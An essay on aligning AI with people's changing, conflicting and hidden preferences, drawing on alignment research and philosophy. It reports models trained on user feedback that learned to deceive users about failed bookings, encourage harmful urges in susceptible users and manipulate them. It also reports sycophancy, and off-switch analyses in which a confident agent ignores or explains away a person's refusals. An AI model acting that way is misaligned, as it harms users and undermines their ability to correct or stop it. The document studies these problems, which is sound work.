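The loop also makes the error harder to detect. A woman who started with no craving would reach 0.65 after ten nights, and one who started at 0.5 would reach 0.83. The gap between them would shrink from 0.5 to less than 0.2, so a measurement on the tenth night would be a poor guide to what either wanted at first.

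These numbers are invented, and people also get bored of things. If each feeding closed only a thousandth of the gap, ten feedings would raise the craving from 0.2 to just 0.208. The loop's importance therefore depends on how strongly a particular want responds to feeding, which takes experiments to find out.

### Whose preferences count, the earlier or the later?

Even a system that could predict these changes perfectly would need a rule for judging them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that the usual methods assume a person's reward function stays fixed. They propose a model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which an action can change the person as well as the world. The person's state of mind, θ, covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The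 system still adds up rewards over a series of steps:

total = sum over every step t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here s_t is the situation, a_t is the system's action, and s_{t+1} is the situation that follows. The formula does not specify which θ to use for scoring.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would score the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the second showing cancels out the first, and the third makes converting him better than doing nothing. If it scores every showing by Bob's final views, converting him scores higher than doing nothing from the first showing.

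A system that followed Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist from the start, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he ever changed his mind. Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it even after he finds that he hates it.

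Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules:

| Rule | Whose preferences score each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Changing people pays if their new preferences are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The person can't change their mind, and may end up like Derek |
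| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It ignores improvements the system could help with, and can still push people as it pushed Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, with no thought for later steps | The system is less capable and can still influence people for quick gains |
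| Privileged | A single set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing passes |

Under the last rule, the AI can consider a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might come to have. From those plans, the AI picks one that can't be improved by one of these functions without becoming worse by another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because his original self would object to even one conspiracy theory.

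Some of these rules resemble current practice. Training a recommender system to maximise engagement over a long period comes close to the real-time rule. The usual way of training language models on people's ratings is closer to the final rule, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases where a change is irreversible. They prove that, under the real-time rule, a system that looks far enough ahead always gains by influencing the person if the changed person would score higher on average in the long run. But a system that looks only one step ahead may serve clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

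Suppose the system offers swimming lessons to someone who dreads water, and that person scores the first lesson at −100 but loves every later one. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would want the instructor to encourage the learner. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem may not reveal which influence is legitimate, even if the system already knows every preference a person might have and how each could change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends through changes in preferences without a theory of how to do it.

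### Models that learned to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a reward for pleasing users is enough to produce manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. The chatbot already had safety training, but it learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In another set, a booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

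The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, usually by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York. When the researchers had a therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing.

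No real people took part, and the researchers built the susceptible users to reward bad advice. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The therapy chatbot also fed urges that users already had. A third set of conversations came closer to showing a change in preferences. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

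Milder versions have since appeared in real products. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans do. It also warns that users' ratings can strengthen this tendency, because developers train models to match what users like in the moment. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision to withdraw overly flattering updates as a sign that such cases aren't rare.

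### What a few weeks of use can change

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the relationship-seeking versions.

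Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking, like the one Robinson and Berridge found with drugs. The evidence is weaker here, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. But the falling ratings show that a company training its model on first impressions would overestimate how much warmth people want after a month.

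Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Among those assigned to discuss impersonal topics, neither share changed much.

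Using the AI evidently changed what people said they wanted. In the shorter experiments, people who had initially preferred a human thought better of the AI's emotional support after trying it. The percentages don't show whether these people had simply learned that the AI was a good listener or were becoming dependent on it.

Serving one want can also affect another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people that compared a chatbot that affirmed its users' views with a neutral one. Users of the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. This seemed to be partly because they felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the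 people in their lives. The woman could similarly start to enjoy her sister's calls less if the agent always agreed with her and her sister didn't.

These trials and the training experiments cover different parts of the loop. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible connection in which agreeable replies bring a user back, the user confides more, and the system uses those details to steer the user towards a hidden aim. It adds that the studies it cites don't establish the whole loop.

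### Knowing someone's weaknesses

An agent that models a person's biases can interpret her behaviour better, but it can also use what it learns to influence her. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that it is therefore more dangerous for a system to learn a person's irrationalities than her values. A system that has learned only her irrationalities can achieve its goals only by exploiting them, whereas one that has learned only her values has to offer her something worthwhile.

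They illustrate this with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Let a measure how far a video is from the user's tastes, and b how far it is from their weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. Then

chance of watching to the end = e^(−a − b)

value to the user = 10 − 100 × a

The value is relative to whatever else the user could have done with the time. Suppose the service has two videos to choose from:

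| Video | a | b | Chance of watching | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull series full of cliff-hangers | 0.3 | 0 | 74% | −20 |
| A film they would love, slow to start | 0.05 | 0.5 | 58% | +5 |

A service that has both measures and is built to maximize completed views picks the series. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, users of such a service finished about 77% of videos but ended up 2.4 points worse off on average. When the service always picked the video closest to the user's tastes, users finished only 46% but ended up about 3 points better off.

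A service that started out knowing only the user's tastes did less harm at first, then more as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. Limiting a service to knowledge of someone's values therefore protects them only temporarily, at best. The simulation also suggests that a system's goal matters more than its knowledge, since the services that scored −2.4 and +3 could both have known everything about the user. The house agent may need to know that the woman is weak-willed at ten at night to lock her messages away when she asks, but the same fact would help an agent with a different goal keep her reading.

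This is exploitation, but the simulated user's preferences never change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the next step "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a person's wishes towards its own aims while appearing to serve them.

### Why covert influence can fail

An AI that has the means to influence people covertly may not succeed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,160 American voters first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, the researchers instructed some voters' chatbots to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other voters used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one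 openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question measure, the covert argument had a detectable effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

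One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, though, because people whose earlier conversations suggested more chances to raise the subject had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open arguments. Even so, people were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

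Part of the gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. When people had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, but still less than a third of the open one. Velez and colleagues also note that they only gave their model instructions, whereas a determined company could train one specifically to persuade.

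Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds in conversation, mainly by supplying more information faster. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuading people this well outside studies. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could make them more confident. If this holds more widely, a system that keeps agreeing with someone may not entrench their opinions as quickly as the craving calculation suggests.

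Cravings differ from opinions, though, and the house agent doesn't have to wait for a subject to come up, because it controls the bedroom screen and can show the messages there every night. The results of Velez and colleagues give good reason to doubt that an agent could talk the woman into missing her former partner through passing remarks, but they are much weaker evidence about a cue that appears at the same hour each evening in a place where she already reaches for her phone.

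People's preferences may also be fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But they saw their old answers before judging them, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that people sometimes accept an answer as their own when it isn't, so someone whose preferences had drifted slowly might not notice.

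### Telling a shift from learning and growth

Using a system can change what people want by teaching them something. If the agent showed the woman that she sleeps an hour less on nights when she reads the messages, and she stopped wanting to read them, few people would call that manipulation. She might also grow to enjoy evenings with friends, which she used to find tiring. The agent caused both changes by serving her, so both are preference shifts in the broad sense. The worrying shifts come from repetition, cues or deception, and give her no better reason to want what she now wants.

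The size of a change doesn't show which kind it is. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", a limit on how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences. With a total limit of 0.1 on the craving scale, the agent could feed the woman's craving once, raising it from 0.2 to 0.28, but a second feeding would break the limit, so the loop would have stopped early. But the limit could also stop the agent from telling her something that would change her mind at once, such as that her former partner had been lying to her about money.

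How the change came about is a better guide. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Franklin and colleagues write that people also have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how their wants are formed. Even without knowing her hidden desires, the woman could tell the agent in advance that it may give her facts but may not leave things in her path to see whether she picks them up.

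A person's sense of having learned something doesn't show that she has. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed participants' beliefs substantially, and participants found the one promoting the conspiracy more informative. When the researchers later corrected the false claims, the effect reversed. This suggests testing a changed want by telling the person what was false or hidden and seeing whether the change survives.

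The test works better for beliefs than for cravings, because a person can know exactly how a craving began and still feel it. To test the messages, the agent could, with the woman's agreement, leave them off the screen in randomly chosen weeks. If she opened them much less in those weeks, the screen was probably driving her reading. To see whether the display had also strengthened the craving, the agent would need to compare her with similar people who had never had the display, or have measured her craving before the display started. If she read more and more while her morning ratings of the evenings fell, that would suggest the messages were drawing her in without much benefit. Ratings of the friendlier chatbots fell in much the same way in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

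Suppose instead that she enjoys reading the messages every night, knows what the agent did and is glad of it. If asked beforehand, she would have refused. The tests might show how her wants changed, but that refusal and her later gladness would both be sincere.

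## Which of a person's conflicting wants should be granted?

Suppose the agent has correctly inferred that the woman wants calmer evenings, feels a pull towards the old messages at ten, means to be asleep by eleven, and wants her former partner back without knowing it. The agent can't satisfy all of these wants at once. It can't choose between them by gathering more data, because the choice depends on which of them ought to count.

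### Six candidates

Gabriel objects to nearly all of the six aims on his list, but each also has a good argument in its favour:

| What the agent serves | Best argument | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | She stays in charge and can predict what the agent will do | Her words leave too much out |
| Intentions | The agent also respects what she took for granted | They may be harmful or misinformed |
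| Revealed preferences | The agent can observe them and respond at once | They may be harmful or too modest |
| Informed preferences | They leave out errors due to ignorance and bad reasoning | They may still be harmful |
| Wellbeing | It rules out helping her harm herself | She may not be entitled to what is good for her |
| Values | They can combine the other aims and set limits on them | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

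One of the three problems Gabriel raises with revealed preferences is that people have preferences about how others live. This matters especially for hidden wants. Some people object to others' sexuality or private behaviour, and some want to see others fail painfully. An agent that automatically counted every preference would help its user restrict or hurt someone else.

Better information doesn't necessarily remove such preferences. The philosopher David Hume held that someone can know all the facts, reason well about how to get what she wants, and still aim at harm. Others, including Immanuel Kant, thought that reason also applies to the choice of aims. On their view, a person who gives up her friends and her health to count blades of grass is irrational. But they don't agree on which aims are rational, so their view gives an agent little guidance.

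Another problem with serving the woman's wellbeing is that she might find the result pointless, even if an agent got her to bed by eleven and out with friends every weekend. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own aims.

Gabriel favors aligning AI with values, which would let the agent follow her wishes within limits that protect other people. Those limits would stop it from pestering her former partner, but they wouldn't determine whether it should show her the messages or lock them away.

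Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, asks when a machine may deny someone what they seem to want, since a machine that never did would help a compulsive gambler keep gambling. Christian suggests four possible grounds, based on how parents treat children. A parent may have aims that conflict with the child's, expect the child to be grateful later, put the child's "higher" purposes first, or know what is good for the child. If the machine acted on aims of its own, its makers would be deciding how a user spends her evenings. Expecting gratitude is risky when the machine can change what she will be grateful for. Putting her higher purposes first sounds more respectful but requires a way to tell which purposes are higher.

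### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to choose between a person's conflicting wants using only that person's own attitudes. Course notes from Pomona College set out the main definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act.

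Frankfurt illustrated the difference with a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt also compared two drug addicts. One, the unwilling addict, doesn't want to act on his craving. When he does, he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, never considers which of his desires he should act on.

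This gives the agent a reason to lock the messages away if the woman wishes the pull towards them had no power over her. But it doesn't help with a desire she is unaware of. When she says she doesn't want her former partner back, she is making a claim about which desires she has. The unwilling addict rejects a craving he knows he has, whereas she doesn't know about her longing and so hasn't rejected it in that sense.

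The Pomona notes raise several questions that work as objections. If a second-order volition can overrule a craving, perhaps a third-order volition can overrule the second-order one, and it isn't clear why anyone should stop at the second level. A person's upbringing may also have shaped both levels, in which case the agreement between them may not make the person any freer.

People's second-order desires aren't always what they really want. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he grew up believing that this is a sin and wishes he had the strength to turn Jim in. By Frankfurt's test, Huck's loyalty to his friend keeps him from having the will he wants, yet most readers think that loyalty is the best thing about him.

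### A better-informed self

According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of her would recommend. The philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

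Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states Railton's view as a formula:

x is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want x

The formula refers to what the adviser wants for the actual person because their situations differ. An adviser who already knows everything has no use for a library, but would still want his less informed self to use one.

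Theories based on what a fully informed version of a person would want them to want can correct the person's mistakes without imposing someone else's tastes. They could also support a hidden wish. Suppose a woman wants her former partner back but denies it. If a fully informed version of her would want her to have that wish, it would count in favour of a reunion despite her denial.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that a single adviser may not be able to take in every life a person could lead. The adviser would have to experience each life to know what it is like, but some experiences depend on not knowing about the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other options society holds for her. An adviser who had already tried those options couldn't experience her life as she does. One possible fix is for the adviser to forget each life before starting the next and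 recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work, since it isn't clear that someone could combine so many incompatible points of view and judge them fairly.

Connie Rosati asked why anyone should care what the adviser thinks. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Complete information might change someone so much that her adviser's recommendations no longer moved her. Rosati also argued that such theories identify a person with her current motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. The woman might long for her former partner but want to become someone who doesn't. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals can count among her motives. That seems right, but the adviser then has to weigh her ideal against her longing, which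 is the same conflict the agent started with.

Shemmer also points out that the adviser can't reasonably want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so its recommendations depend on what information it could reliably pass on. Suppose the adviser knows that the woman's former partner has stopped lying. She would still be foolish to trust him unless she had a reliable way to find that out.

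### Does an extrapolated person have one answer?

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He meant it for humanity as a whole, but introduced it with the example of one man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a clear sense he wants B.

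Fred's case is easy because his aim is fixed and he is wrong about just one fact. The woman's wants might change as she learned more, and the result could depend on the order in which she learned things. Suppose she hears her sister's account of the relationship and then rereads every message. With the account in mind, she finds the messages manipulative and never wants to see him again. If she had reread the messages first, she might have been so moved that she discounted her sister's account, even though she would have known the same facts in the end.

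If the agent simulated 1,000 such paths, 600 might end with her wanting him back and 400 with her glad he was gone. Following the majority would mean ignoring 400 versions of her who were just as well informed. Yudkowsky expected some extrapolations to diverge like this, and wanted the AI to act only where they agreed. That precaution is sensible, but the method may then give no answer when a person is deeply divided.

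In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who try to do what ants want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. In one version, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease. When the ants start dying in large numbers, nobody knows why. In another, the humans identify a deadly fungus but may take only actions that ants could recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

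Conitzer then removes this restriction and has the humans do what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after much controversy, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question of what the ants would want has a meaningful answer, because ants that could understand it would have to be different from real ants. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mostly on its own view of what is good for them.

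The problem is much less severe for the woman. She knows what it is to miss someone, even if she doesn't realize that she misses someone now, and the agent could explain its theory to her in a sentence. But the more an extrapolation changes her, the more the agent resembles the Council.

### When the denied want may be the truer one

Frankfurt's theory resolves conflicts between a person's wants by what she consciously endorses. But her circumstances can shape what she endorses as well as what she craves. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has adjusted it to what she can get. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished such changes, which happen without the person noticing, from a deliberate effort to want less. Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable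 supply of clean water and felt no anger about it until a government education programme reached them.

The woman's denial could be sour grapes too. If she decided she didn't want her former partner only after he stopped answering her, an agent that took her at her word would be acting on her disappointment as much as on what she wants.

An agent that ignored unconscious desires would therefore side with a person's conscious ones. When shame or fear has taught her what she may admit to wanting, following only her conscious wishes reinforces that lesson. A want she denies may then be her best clue to a life she would prefer.

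Knobe (2011), an experimental philosopher, describes a man who had desires of this kind but was well aware of them. Mark Pierpont travelled the world preaching that gay people could be "cured", while fighting his own attraction to men. One observer might say that Pierpont really wanted to be with a man and had picked up from society the idea that this was wrong. Another might say that he was really a Christian whose desires got in the way of the life he valued.

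MindBlog's *Searching for the True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe as saying that many people believe the true self lies in suppressed urges, whereas philosophers have usually located it in rational reflection. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes a different answer from the writer Noah Millman, who thought Pierpont would see his "real" self as the one in conflict, since the desires and the repression both came from him.

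Experiments suggest that people decide such cases largely by their own morals. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman asked 803 Americans about people whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to think a change reflected someone's true self if it was a moral improvement. Liberals and conservatives also tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own politics. This political effect was much larger than in the original experiment they repeated (effect sizes of .35 and .04). Newman, De Freitas and Knobe report in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2014) that moral judgments also affect people's beliefs about what someone values and whether they are happy.

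People may still be right about some true selves. But an agent that learned from human judgments which desires are "really" someone's own would be learning a good deal about the judges' own values. Depending on which community's opinions it was trained on, it might encourage Pierpont to find a boyfriend or help him stay celibate.

### Two men who deny what they want

Suppose Martin sincerely says he isn't gay, and Paul sincerely says he wishes his brother no harm. An agent has somehow established that both are wrong, because Martin is attracted to men and Paul would like to see his brother ruined.

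The agent has correctly inferred what both men desire, so accuracy doesn't distinguish the cases. The men's attitudes don't either, since each would be horrified to learn of his desire and would want it to have no power over him.

The clearest difference is that Paul's wish can come true only if his brother loses something. Martin's wish requires another man's consent, and if that man agrees, nobody else loses anything they are entitled to. Martin's parents might say the relationship would hurt them, but their objection is a preference about how someone else lives. If the agent counted such preferences automatically, a family that disapproved strongly enough could veto any relationship.

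The possible harm is enough to show that the agent shouldn't grant Paul's wish, however deep his hostility goes. It doesn't show which of Martin's wants to serve, since neither wrongs anyone. For that, it helps to know what his denial depends on, and whether he would keep it up if nobody could punish or shame him:

| Why he rejects the desire | Would he still reject it without the pressure? | Who would pay if it came true? | What follows |
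|---|---|---|---|
| Martin fears losing his family | No | Nobody, given consent | The denied want has the stronger claim |
| Martin's faith matters more to him than a relationship | Yes | Perhaps Martin | His rejection has the stronger claim |
| Paul loves his brother | Yes | His brother | The agent shouldn't grant the wish |
| Paul fears prison | No | His brother | The agent still shouldn't grant it |

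The argument that a denied want may be the truer one can apply to both men. If only the fear of prison holds Paul back, his hostility may be as authentic as Martin's attraction, but that doesn't give him a right to act on it.

There is some evidence that family pressure can contribute to a denial like Martin's. Psychologists have found that people who saw their fathers as both controlling and homophobic had a wider gap between their stated sexual orientation and their results on a reaction-time task. But such tasks are weak evidence about any one person, so the finding can't show which row of the table Martin belongs in.

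It can also be hard to say what counts as pressure. If Martin believes that God forbids him to love a man, an atheist may call the belief a threat he absorbed in childhood, while a fellow believer may call it his best reason. To choose between these views, the agent would again have to judge which wants belong to Martin's true self. It can decide Paul's case without that judgment, because Paul's brother has a claim not to be harmed whichever wants belong to Paul's true self.

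Granting Paul's wish only in fantasy might not be safe either. Christian discusses Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", in which a nursery reads children's thoughts and creates whatever they want, much like the Id-Machine in *Forbidden Planet*. The scenes turn violent, and a psychologist concludes that the room now encourages destructive thoughts instead of releasing them.

### The reasons behind a preference

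If an agent knows only that Paul wants his brother to suffer, it can do little except grant the wish or refuse it. It could do more if it knew why. For example, if Paul believes that his brother cheated him out of their father's house, the agent could help him check the will or ask for his share.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference only ranks options and leaves out why one seemed better. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: a person judges the options by each value she cares about, weighs those values against one another as far as she can, and acts on the result. If an AI knows only the result, it can't tell what she would choose when the circumstances change.

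Sometimes a person's values can't be weighed against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither, without finding the two equally good. If the two were equally good, adding $50 to one option would settle the choice, but it would sway hardly anyone.

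The woman might be in this position if she compared life with her former partner to her current life. A reward function has to give each life a number. If it gave 6.1 to one and 6.0 to the other, the agent would work towards a life that she doesn't prefer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards that suit their roles. They suggest that a good assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and refuse a direct request to hurt somebody.

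This handles Paul well, and it would keep the agent from choosing a life for the woman. But people disagree about what makes a good assistant. One community might agree that a good assistant helps Martin accept that he is gay, and another that it protects him from temptation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide such standards collectively. They also argue that the people most directly affected by a harm should sometimes have more say about it than the majority. In Martin's case, that would give extra weight to the views of people who have lived with the same conflict, though they may also disagree with each other.

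In the woman's case too, the answer depends on why she left her former partner. If she left because he frightened her, her refusal to have him back should count for more than her longing, even if the longing is stronger. If she loved him and left because her friends disapproved, the longing should count for more.

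## When should a system act on a guess, ask or hold back?

Whether the woman's longing should count depends partly on why she left her former partner, and the agent doesn't know why. It could act on its best guess, ask her, or leave the matter alone. The right choice depends on how sure the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### A game in which only one player knows the aim

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats helping someone as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are rewarded according to how much the human values the outcome, but only the human knows what she values. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

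Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if no robot were learning from them. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask, because both gain when the robot learns what the human wants. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to her and a staple 0.51. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot would then overestimate how much she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If she made one of each instead, she would give up 0.02 points on her own turn, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50 points.

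The woman could teach the agent in a similar way by taking her sister's call on an evening when she would rather skip it. But she can't teach it about a desire she doesn't know she has. Assistance games assume that the human knows her own reward, as does newer work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

### Why an unsure robot waits

A related paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), gives the robot three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her either to allow the plan or to switch the robot off. Let U be what the plan is worth to her, where switching off is worth 0. If she always chooses correctly, then

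value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

value of deciding alone = max(average of U, 0)

Waiting is never worse, because she lets the good plans through and stops the bad ones.

Suppose the house agent has inferred a want and planned how to serve it. It estimates a 0.7 chance that she endorses the want. The plan is worth 10 points to her if she does and −30 if she doesn't, and asking her subtracts 1 point for the time and attention it takes.

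| What the agent does | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the guess | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 | −2 |
| Asks, and acts only if she says yes | 0.7 × 10 − 1 | 6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent should ask, even though its guess is probably right. If the other numbers stay the same, asking is best when the chance that she endorses the want is between 10% and about 97%. Below that range, she is so likely to say no that the question isn't worth the bother. Above it, the bother of asking outweighs the mistakes it would prevent.

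*Value of Information* (2026) gives a general version of this rule for AI agents. The agent estimates how much each possible question's answer would improve its decision, on average. It then asks the best question if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In the woman's case, the agent can score no better than 0 without asking, so the answer is worth 7 points, and asking loses 1. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that information has no value if it doesn't change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do or what its actions are worth. For example, there would be no value in asking the woman if the agent would book the restaurant table whatever she said.

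### When a confident agent stops listening

The robot can lose its reason to wait if it is certain about the plan and thinks the human makes mistakes. Suppose it is sure a plan is worth 10 points but expects her to refuse by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 9 points on average, so it goes ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about what the human wants will defer only to someone perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot needs some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone.

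Ignoring a person is sometimes reasonable. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent with a theory about someone's unconscious mind may start to ignore an adult in the same way.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the woman would be glad of a reunion, so it values booking the table at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points. It also believes that she is in denial and would refuse half the time whether or not the plan was good for her. Waiting for her answer is then worth half as much, 3 points, so the agent books the table without asking. A robot never gains by consulting someone whose answers are unrelated to what is good for her, and the agent treats the woman's answers as unrelated when it explains away her denials.

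The possibilities a system considers also have to include the true one. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error in its reward function. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal odds, and another is always worth 1. A robot without the error can learn from her orders which action to take. The error turns a minus sign into a plus, so a faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever she says. She therefore loses 50 points 5% of the time. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the robot could gain for her in all the other cases.

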